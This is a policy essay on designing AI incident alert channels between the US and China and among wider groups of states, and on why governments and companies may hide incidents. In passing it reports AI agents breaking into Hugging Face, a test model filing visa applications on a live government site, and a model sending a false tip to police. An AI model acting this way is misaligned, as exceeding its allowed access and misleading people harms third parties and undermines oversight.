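The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and the bulletin from the state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), mentions only AI. The difference is harmless if both terms cover the same systems. But if Washington took "super intelligence" to mean only the most powerful models, an incident with an ordinary model would count only in Beijing.

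Bessent described the channel again in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that each government would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. If the channel is limited to such warnings, it would not cover one government asking about the other country's models, for example if Chinese officials found an American agent in a Chinese power company's network.

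Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They announced no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for closer communication to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reported. Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

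Much about the channel is still unknown. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The governments have also not published a promise to send alerts or a deadline for sending them. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

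Beijing is twelve or thirteen hours ahead of Washington, so normal office hours in the two capitals never overlap. Without night staff, an alert sent during one side's working day would always arrive when the other side's office was closed.

The last round of talks gives some idea of who might answer an AI alert. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while several Chinese agencies, including the internet regulator and the science ministry, took part in a supporting role. Washington treated the talks as specialised risk management, while Beijing treated them more as a way to steady the whole relationship. That is worrying for an emergency line, because Beijing might stop answering it when relations deteriorate.

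Karson and Koh recall in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls to Beijing went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan. A separate telephone link between the two countries' defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. If an American official had requested one when OpenAI's agents started breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, the call would not have begun until 13 July.

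### Three designs for the line

Researchers were working on such a channel before the governments agreed to one. Two of the designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, and share an author. Karson and Koh published provisional recommendations in the newsletter Logogram after the May summit. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum, AIRID, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*.

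| | Karson and Koh | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Technical facts about urgent incidents | Shared definitions, routine exchange of information, notification procedures and reviews after incidents |
| Hosts | Civilian agencies | A coordinating group with military and civilian subgroups |
| Routine use | Regular exchanges outside emergencies | Regular meetings |
| Hostile or military incidents | Other channels handle attacks clearly attributed to a state | Existing defence channels adapt to cover military AI in the physical world |

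All the designers want officials to use the channel when nothing is wrong. In *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Routine use shows whether the contacts on the other side still work there, and it gives officials practice in reading each other's messages. It also makes a call less alarming, since officials who get calls only in a crisis will expect the worst when the telephone rings.

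Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead for the United States, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with frontier AI developers. The State Department already runs the US nuclear risk reduction centre, which exchanges notices with Moscow. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and assesses models before release. Pairing diplomats with engineers makes sense because diplomats may need help understanding the alert, and engineers may miss wording that could be taken as a threat. Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because governments often cut off military contacts first.

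Godek and Elmgren take their structure from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. The agreement shows that the two countries can keep up a narrow, regular dialogue for decades, but China cancelled its meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. If a forum had both military and civilian subgroups, a similar dispute might suspend only the military ones, but it could also suspend the whole forum.

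The two designs would handle different numbers of incidents. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. A theft of powerful model weights could meet their definition, but the Medicare breach would not, and the break-in at Hugging Face probably would not either. This narrow definition would keep the line free for real emergencies, provided the routine exchanges cover the smaller cases. Karson and Koh propose three tiers of use, drawing on an industry body's distinctions between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

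The hardest case is an intrusion that could be either an accident or an attack. The Straits Times reported that the researcher Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that AI agents in its sensitive infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. This reassurance may be the channel's most valuable use, but it is hard to reconcile with Karson and Koh's rule that the channel is not a place to discuss attribution, because saying that a company's agent acted without orders is both a technical statement and a claim about who is to blame.

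Their wording leaves room for such a message, since they exclude only incidents that are *clearly* hostile and attributed to a state. An unexplained intrusion would stay within the channel's scope until somebody blamed a government for it. But a minister might do that publicly within hours, and the two sides would then lose the channel when they most needed it. It would be better to let either side send facts about any intrusion, whatever its politicians say, and to discuss blame elsewhere.

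Even a perfect alert can cause alarm if the recipient does not know what the sender will do next. The researcher Isaak Mengesha has suggested that responders exchange their plans in advance. If Chinese officials knew, for example, that American companies would cut off whole blocks of internet addresses during an outbreak of rogue agents, they would be less likely to mistake this for the start of a cyberattack. But a full plan would reveal weak points, so governments would probably share only an outline. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

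### Networks that already answer at night

Police forces have had round-the-clock contacts for computer crime since 1997, when the G8 group of large economies set up a network. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, made such contacts a treaty requirement. Each of the roughly eighty countries that have joined must name a contact point that is available at all hours, has trained staff and can quickly reach its counterparts.

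Suppose that an AI agent running on a rented server in the Netherlands breaks into a hospital in Japan. The steps would be roughly as follows:

1. The Japanese police ask their own contact point to call the Dutch one.
2. The Dutch contact point gives technical advice and has the hosting company preserve its logs, or passes the request to an authority that can order this.
3. The company keeps the data for at least sixty days while Japan prepares a formal legal request for the contents.
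4. If the logs show that the agent's instructions came through a third country, the Dutch authorities quickly disclose enough for Japan to identify the next company in the chain.
5. Japan calls the contact point in the third country.

The network works because the request is small and standard. The Dutch officer only has to decide whether a valid request has arrived, not how serious the break-in is or whether AI was involved. But preserving the logs does not stop the agent, and the treaty has no procedure for warning other hospitals.

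A newer UN convention against cybercrime copies this arrangement. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification. It could eventually bring in countries that have stayed out of the Budapest Convention, including China, which signed the UN treaty at its opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention but did not sign the UN treaty then, so at that point the two leading AI powers had signed different treaties.

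Both treaties concern crime, so the contacts may be unable to help if nobody has committed one. When a developer's own agent misbehaves during a test, it is far from clear that anyone has committed a crime.

A UN directory that opened in May 2024 avoids this problem because it covers serious cyber incidents between states, regardless of who or what caused them. Participation is voluntary, and contacts are not obliged to reply to messages. Each government can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and more than a hundred have done so. The UN's disarmament office tests every six months whether the contacts respond. Like the IAEA's simplest exercise, this test shows who answers but not whether they can do anything useful afterwards.

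Governments could use the directory to send AI alerts with very little change. They could add a box for suspected AI involvement to the standard message, so that they could send it before they were sure. The technical contact, usually a national cybersecurity team, would understand an incident involving an AI agent in a government portal, but would be the wrong office to handle a chatbot that worsens its users' psychosis.

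### Proposals for a wider circle

The line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, and most other countries are in the same position. Several governments have therefore proposed wider arrangements.

Singapore's scheme is a voluntary pilot from October 2026 for sharing incidents and near misses. Including near misses is welcome, because almost none of the binding rules cover them. They are probably also easier to collect voluntarily than by law, since a regulator would rarely know that a company had left one out. But a voluntary scheme is better suited to learning from incidents than to raising an alarm, because it depends on the sender's goodwill for a report to arrive in time to warn anyone.

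Ministers of the G7, the large democracies that remained after Russia was excluded from the G8, have also been discussing the subject. The police network is a useful precedent for the group because it started with a small membership and later became part of a treaty that other countries could join. The G7 includes the country where most leading Western developers are based, but it does not include China, so its members could not rely on it to learn about a failure at a Chinese company.

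Canada has proposed a technology stability board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the European Union and 24 countries, including the United States and China. It was not created by treaty and its decisions are not binding, but its members publicly review one another's progress. If Canada's board followed this model, it could help the countries that matter most agree on common definitions and a severity scale. It would be less suited to emergencies, since financial regulators usually manage those through their own crisis contacts.

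Finland and Norway also have a joint initiative. Both rely on frontier models from abroad, so they have good reason to want a warning system that does not require membership in a group of great powers.

In an October 2026 letter, a group of scientists asked for an international register of AI incidents. It would give governments a common record, which they now lack, and could help investigators see when incidents in different countries share a cause. Gomez and colleagues said this was one of the checks that only a central body could make. To serve as an alarm, the register would also need staff who read new entries day and night and know whom to call.

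Truby argues for the UN because AI failures can reach countries that no club would think to invite. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a forum for governments and a scientific panel on AI, but neither has an emergency role. The *emergency platform*, which the Secretary-General proposed in a policy brief of March 2023, is a closer fit. It would be temporary, with the Secretary-General convening governments, UN agencies, companies and others when a crisis spread across several regions and sectors. His examples included large-scale disruption in cyberspace and unforeseen events. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, governments asked him to develop protocols for such platforms, but only within his existing powers.

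American opposition is a serious obstacle to any universal scheme. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But an alert network need not regulate anything, and the United States has accepted reporting duties for nuclear accidents for decades. Supporters of the network would probably do better to present it as a telephone directory than as the start of a world AI agency.

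### Receiving, verifying, declaring, directing

These proposals are easier to compare if we separate the four tasks someone must do: receive the alert, verify it, declare an emergency if there is one, and direct the response.

| Job | Line between two countries | Club of countries | Universal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Fast, but serves only two | Serves its members | Serves everyone, if it has staff day and night |
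| Verify | Weak, since each side mostly has its own evidence | Strong, if members pool their technical experts | Can question governments, but must borrow experts |
| Declare | Only if both agree | Carries weight among members | Carries the most weight |
| Direct | No; each side commands its own agencies | Members can agree on joint steps | Can recommend, and rarely order |

When many countries need to receive alerts, a hub requires far fewer lines than linking every pair directly. Direct links between *n* countries take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, which is 45 for a club of ten and 18,528 for the 193 members of the UN. With a hub such as the IAEA's emergency centre, the UN members would need only 193. However, the hub adds a handover that can fail. Suppose an alert has to pass from a company to its government, then to the hub, then to another government. If each step works within the hour nine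 times in ten, all three work only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The nuclear convention deals with this sensibly by requiring a state to notify both the IAEA and the affected countries, and allowing it to contact those countries directly.

Verification is harder for AI than for radiation, because the best evidence is in a developer's logs, and the investigators who examined the July break-in had to work inside OpenAI. A club has an advantage here, because nine countries and the EU founded a network of public AI safety institutes in November 2024, whose staff test models and have run joint exercises. They could at least judge whether a company's explanation was plausible and, if they had access to the model, try to reproduce the behaviour. China is not a member, so its government might reject their findings about a Chinese model. Companies might also withhold the facts from the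 institutes.

A universal body would be most useful for declaring an emergency. If the United States alone announced an emergency at a Chinese laboratory, many governments would suspect that the announcement was motivated by a trade dispute. A UN official could make the announcement and arouse less suspicion, as the head of WHO does, but would need criteria agreed in advance and advisers who understood the technology. None of the proposals for AI yet specifies who that official would be. Declarations also matter less if the lower-level alerts work, since governments mostly need information on the first night.

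### What could a coordinator order?

International coordinators can seldom command anyone directly. WHO can only advise, and the UN Emergency Relief Coordinator needs a country's consent. The UN Security Council can bind every state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

With AI there is a further difficulty, since private companies run the systems. Suppose that an American developer's agent, running on servers in Ireland, gets into the controls of a Norwegian water company. A coordinator in Geneva would have to reach at least four parties:

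| Step | Who can take or order it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The developer, or a government with legal power over it | The developer may not know which agent it is, or may have lost control of it |
| Disconnect the server and save its logs | The hosting company, or the Irish authorities | Disconnecting it too early may destroy evidence |
| Switch the pumps to manual control | The water company, or the Norwegian government | Too few staff may know how to run them by hand |
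| Warn other water companies | National cybersecurity teams | The warning may describe the weakness to attackers |

The Norwegian government can take most measures to limit the damage at home without anyone's permission, but it depends on the developer or another government's laws to stop the agent. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. These powers cover American companies that offer their models in the EU. But officials would normally have to build a case first, so the powers are of little use on the first night. California's SB 53 does not give the state's emergency office the power to switch off a model.

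Nobody can issue an effective order to stop a model that anyone can download. A regulator can have the original files removed from a website, but copies on thousands of private computers will keep working. The coordinator would then help most by warning the likely victims.

A coordinator would mostly have to rely on promises that companies had made beforehand. Developers and cloud providers could each name a duty officer with the authority to stop a model or disconnect a customer, and agree to answer the coordinator's requests within, say, an hour. They could keep the right to refuse if they recorded the reason, as a ship's master must when he does not help a vessel in distress. A company's lawyers might accept that more readily than an order from abroad, and investigators would later have a written record of any refusal.

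## Why would a government or company report against its own interest?

A duty officer can act on an alert only if someone sends it, and the government or company that should send it often has the most to lose by doing so.

Let *R* be the cost of reporting an event, for example in lost customers or closed borders. Let *q* be the chance that outsiders find out anyway, and *S* the added cost of having hidden the event if they do. *S* is counted on top of the damage the event does in any case, and it includes the bad publicity that an honest report would also have brought. Silence pays when

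*R* > *q* × *S*

Suppose that a report would cost a company $10 million, and that it has a 10% chance of being found out, which would cost it $50 million. Hiding the event then costs $5 million on average, half as much as reporting it. There are three ways to make reporting the cheaper choice:

| Remedy | What it takes if nothing else changes |
|---|---|
| Lower *R* | A report costs less than $5 million |
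| Raise *q* | The chance of being found out exceeds 20% |
| Raise *S* | Being found out costs more than $100 million |

Smaller changes can also add up. If *R* falls to $7 million and *q* rises to 15%, hiding costs $7.5 million on average, so the company should report.

Few officials make this calculation, and some report out of duty. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after a practice version of the form failed to load. Anthropic itself told the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). But a warning system that relies on a sense of duty will fail when *R* is largest.

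### Travel bans after Omicron

South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, and its scientists announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The European Union and the United States announced similar restrictions on 26 November, the day WHO named the variant Omicron. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at detecting variants.

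Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. The British restrictions lasted nearly three weeks and the American ones about a month, at the start of South Africa's summer tourist season. Other governments had reason to be cautious, since nobody yet knew how dangerous Omicron was. Still, South Africa was penalized for a warning that mostly benefited others, and any health ministry could see that it would have fewer variants to report if it sequenced fewer viruses.

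The International Health Regulations are meant to limit the travel restrictions that a country faces after it reports an outbreak. A government that significantly restricts travel beyond WHO's advice must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours, but it faces no penalty if the reasons are poor. A fund that compensated countries for prompt reports would probably do more to encourage reporting.

### Protecting pilots and controllers from blame

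Aviation has lowered *R* more successfully. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began soon afterwards, collects such near misses from pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration chose NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run it. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use them to punish anyone. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the system has received more than two million reports. Without a count from before the protection was introduced, that total does not prove that the protection increased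 reporting.

Denmark offers a better comparison. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment and newspaper coverage if they reported their own mistakes. A 2001 law made their reports confidential and protected them from penalties, except in cases such as deliberate harm. Naviair, the country's air traffic service, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the increase probably came from incidents that would previously have gone unreported. The law also made it an offence not to report, so it raised *S* as it lowered *R*, and we can't tell from the figures how much each change contributed.

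Protection from blame does not always persuade companies to take part. NASA also runs a confidential reporting scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of them left because they thought it was ineffective.

### A radioactive cloud that nobody reported

Outside sources can raise *q*. WHO has long said that more than 60% of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources, such as news articles. It found the Wuhan health commission's announcement online and asked China for information on 1 January 2020. China replied on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the Regulations allow. By then China could not have hidden the outbreak, but it still controlled most of the details.

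In nuclear safety, radiation monitors can detect a release without help from the country responsible. In late September and early October 2017, monitors from Norway to Greece detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. No government had reported a release. The IAEA's emergency centre formally asked European networks for their readings, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. The highest reading was 145 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, too little to harm anyone.

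Scientists narrowed down the source in several steps:

1. **The substance.** A reactor accident would also have released iodine and caesium. Stations found almost nothing but ruthenium, which suggested a plant that processes used fuel.
2. **The wind.** Researchers traced the air backwards to the southern Urals, in Russia. They reviewed 1,300 measurements and relied heavily on Romania, whose stations take several readings a day, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*.
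3. **The age of the fuel.** Traces of ruthenium-103, which decays much faster than ruthenium-106, showed that the fuel was fairly fresh. The French radiation institute, IRSN (2018), suggested an accident at Russia's Mayak plant with fuel that had cooled for only about two years.
4. **A possible reason.** Mayak had an order for a powerful radioactive source for a neutrino experiment in Italy. Physics World's *Experts point to Russia as source of radioactive ruthenium leak* reports that researchers considered a failed attempt to make it the most likely cause.

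In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) reported that the mix of stable ruthenium isotopes in the air filters was consistent with civilian nuclear work.

Russia's own weather service reported that ruthenium levels in Argayash, a town 20 miles from Mayak, were 986 times the previous month's. Mayak denied any connection the same day, according to Michigan Public (2017). A panel set up by Rosatom, the state nuclear company, pointed out that nobody had detected ruthenium across the 2,000 kilometres between the Urals and Russia's western border. An international commission of Russian and European experts then called it "impossible" to say whether the cloud came from Mayak, as Bellona's *Experts say large uncertainties still loom around possible radioactive leak* (2018) reported. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear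 regulators, regretted that the commission had reached no joint conclusion and stood by its own analysis of the source.

Nobody has accepted responsibility for the ruthenium-106 release. French estimates put it at 100 to 300 TBq, which would make it Level 5 on INES (the scale applies a multiplier of 6 to ruthenium-106). But because the doses abroad were negligible, Russia could have admitted to the accident and still denied that the notification convention applied. The chance of detection, *q*, was close to 100%, but the penalty for hiding the release, *S*, was very small, so *q* × *S* stayed small.

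### Why treaties carry few penalties

Governments write the treaties that bind them, and few will sign one that lets other countries fine them. Those that object can stay out or leave. Penalties for late reports can also backfire by discouraging anyone who has missed the deadline from reporting at all.

Suppose that reporting an event would cost a company $4 million, and that *q* and *S* are still 10% and $50 million. Hiding the event costs $5 million on average, so the company should report it. Suppose there is also a $2 million fine for missing the deadline, which applies whether the company reports late or is caught. Once the deadline has passed, reporting costs $6 million and hiding the event costs 10% of $52 million, or $5.2 million, on average, so the fine has made hiding it the better choice.

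The solution is to punish concealment much more heavily than lateness. If the fine is $500,000 for reporting an event late and $20 million for concealing it, reporting late costs $4.5 million and concealing the event costs $7 million.

Governments can punish their own officials for silence more easily than they can punish each other. In April 2003 China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing over their handling of SARS. Governments can also fine companies, but the effect depends on the size of the fine. California's maximum of $1 million per violation adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence if *q* is 10%. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion, which adds $120 million at the same *q*. That could persuade a board to report, provided the incident meets the EU's narrow definition.

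### Who would notice an AI incident?

No air filter can detect that an AI agent has escaped its test environment. The evidence is mostly in the developer's own logs, and so is much of the expertise needed to read them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's law as an attempt to rely on companies' expertise while giving the government ways to check their claims. Some outsiders can help with that:

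| Who | What they may notice | Why the warning may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Break-ins, lost data, false messages | They may not know that an AI agent was involved, or whose it was |
| Cloud providers | Unusual traffic or heavy use of rented computers | They see little of what customers run, and the customers pay them |
| Independent evaluators | Dangerous behaviour in tests | They usually need the developer's permission to test a model |
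| Employees | Internal logs and discussions | They may fear for their jobs |

Outsiders have already exposed several incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists independent researchers, hacked companies and government evaluators among those who made recent cases public, along with the developers. Hugging Face, for example, was the first to disclose the July break-in.

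Victims often complain to businesses rather than to agencies that could warn the public. In a European Commission poll cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. If users of AI systems behave similarly, much of what they know about incidents will go to the companies.

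Evaluators also depend on developers for access to models. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the safety institutes get early access because companies agree to it, and enforcement powers would undermine that relationship. An evaluator that reported every suspicion to a regulator might be invited to test fewer models.

Employees are probably best placed to catch deliberate concealment. SB 53 bans retaliation against those who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. But studies in other industries have found that fear of reprisal persists even in anonymous systems. If only six engineers knew about an incident, their manager can probably guess who reported it.

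A company may also fail to report an incident because it hasn't noticed it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. OpenAI also took weeks to notice the breach behind the late Medicare notice. Most reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents less has fewer incidents to report. GovAI therefore recommends rules on which data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to tell whose agent did what. Both would raise *q*, because investigators could trace an agent much as rescuers trace a registered beacon.

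### What Washington and Beijing are not told

Even a government that wants to warn a rival needs to know what happened. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Project Syndicate, October 2026), Lee and Hedlin argue that neither companies in the United States nor those in China currently supply the information a US-China alert channel would need.

In the United States, they write, bills that would make AI companies report incidents to the federal government have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadline. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer, but Lee and Hedlin point out that it is not a regulator. The government also has little capacity of its own to check. The federal centre that tests AI models has an annual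 budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

Lee and Hedlin see a different problem in China. The government has broad power over technology companies, but several agencies share oversight and some lack technical staff. Many experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. Lee and Hedlin want China to bring authority and expertise together, and the United States to make testing compulsory, with outside auditors whom the companies neither choose nor pay.

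Their argument is largely right, but it overstates how little the governments can learn. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, and Chinese operators must report serious network security incidents within hours. The governments learn least about agents that misbehave without causing a legally defined incident. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI.

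Published safety tests would not fill this gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express (*China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). The companies may have tested other models privately, and the firm gave no comparable figure for American developers.

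### Keeping reports secret, and learning from them

A frank incident report describes what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. Other developers could use it to prevent the next accident, but Hoefer notes that it would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. It might also help attackers exploit a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

A government that shares information with a rival risks strengthening it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares AI with the Cold War, when the United States had an interest in safer Soviet controls on nuclear weapons. RAND warns that American help with AI safety could also improve China's AI capabilities, and suggests incident reporting as a safer topic than technical cooperation. That seems right, though an incident report can still reveal capabilities. If Washington told Beijing that an American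 AI agent had broken into a power company through a previously unknown flaw, Chinese officials would learn what the model could do. The alert should therefore cover which systems are at risk and how to protect them, and omit how the developer trained the model.

Secrecy lowers *R*, but it can also keep lessons from those who need them. California's anonymised annual report on incidents must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An annual report is slow to prompt fixes, and anonymity gives companies little protection when only a handful build frontier models.

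Publishing in stages would be better. The regulator could get the full report in confidence, other developers could get a short technical warning within days, and the public could get a fuller account once the weakness was fixed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear exactly how they use it. The Future Society also recommends protection from antitrust law, because companies may worry that regulators will treat this sharing between competitors as collusion.

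### Should reporting be voluntary?

The case for voluntary reporting is strongest for near misses, which are far more common than accidents (up to 300 times as common, by one estimate from healthcare) and easy to hide from a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that voluntary channels suit minor incidents and early warnings better than mandatory ones, and that overly broad legal duties could discourage companies from sharing them. The Future Society adds that compulsory systems can produce poor reports, written only to comply.

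The case against is that companies can stay silent about serious harm when *R* is high, and AI developers compete fiercely. The railways' experience suggests that most companies may not join. Compulsory reporting can also change behaviour. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a 2023 study by Kesari of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

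Reporting of serious incidents should therefore not depend on a company's goodwill. For near misses, Denmark's combination of a legal duty to report and protection from punishment looks more promising than either alone. GovAI recommends a similar approach, with compulsory reports of near misses and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and frankly. The protection would need limits, because the Danish law shields individual controllers, whereas an AI developer is a business that may have profited from taking the risk. It could cover regulators' fines for honest mistakes but leave victims free to sue.

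*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests another incentive, a deposit that developers would pay when they joined a reporting scheme and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. In the example of the company that would lose $10 million by reporting, a deposit of more than $50 million would make silence more expensive, provided the company was sure to forfeit it if caught.
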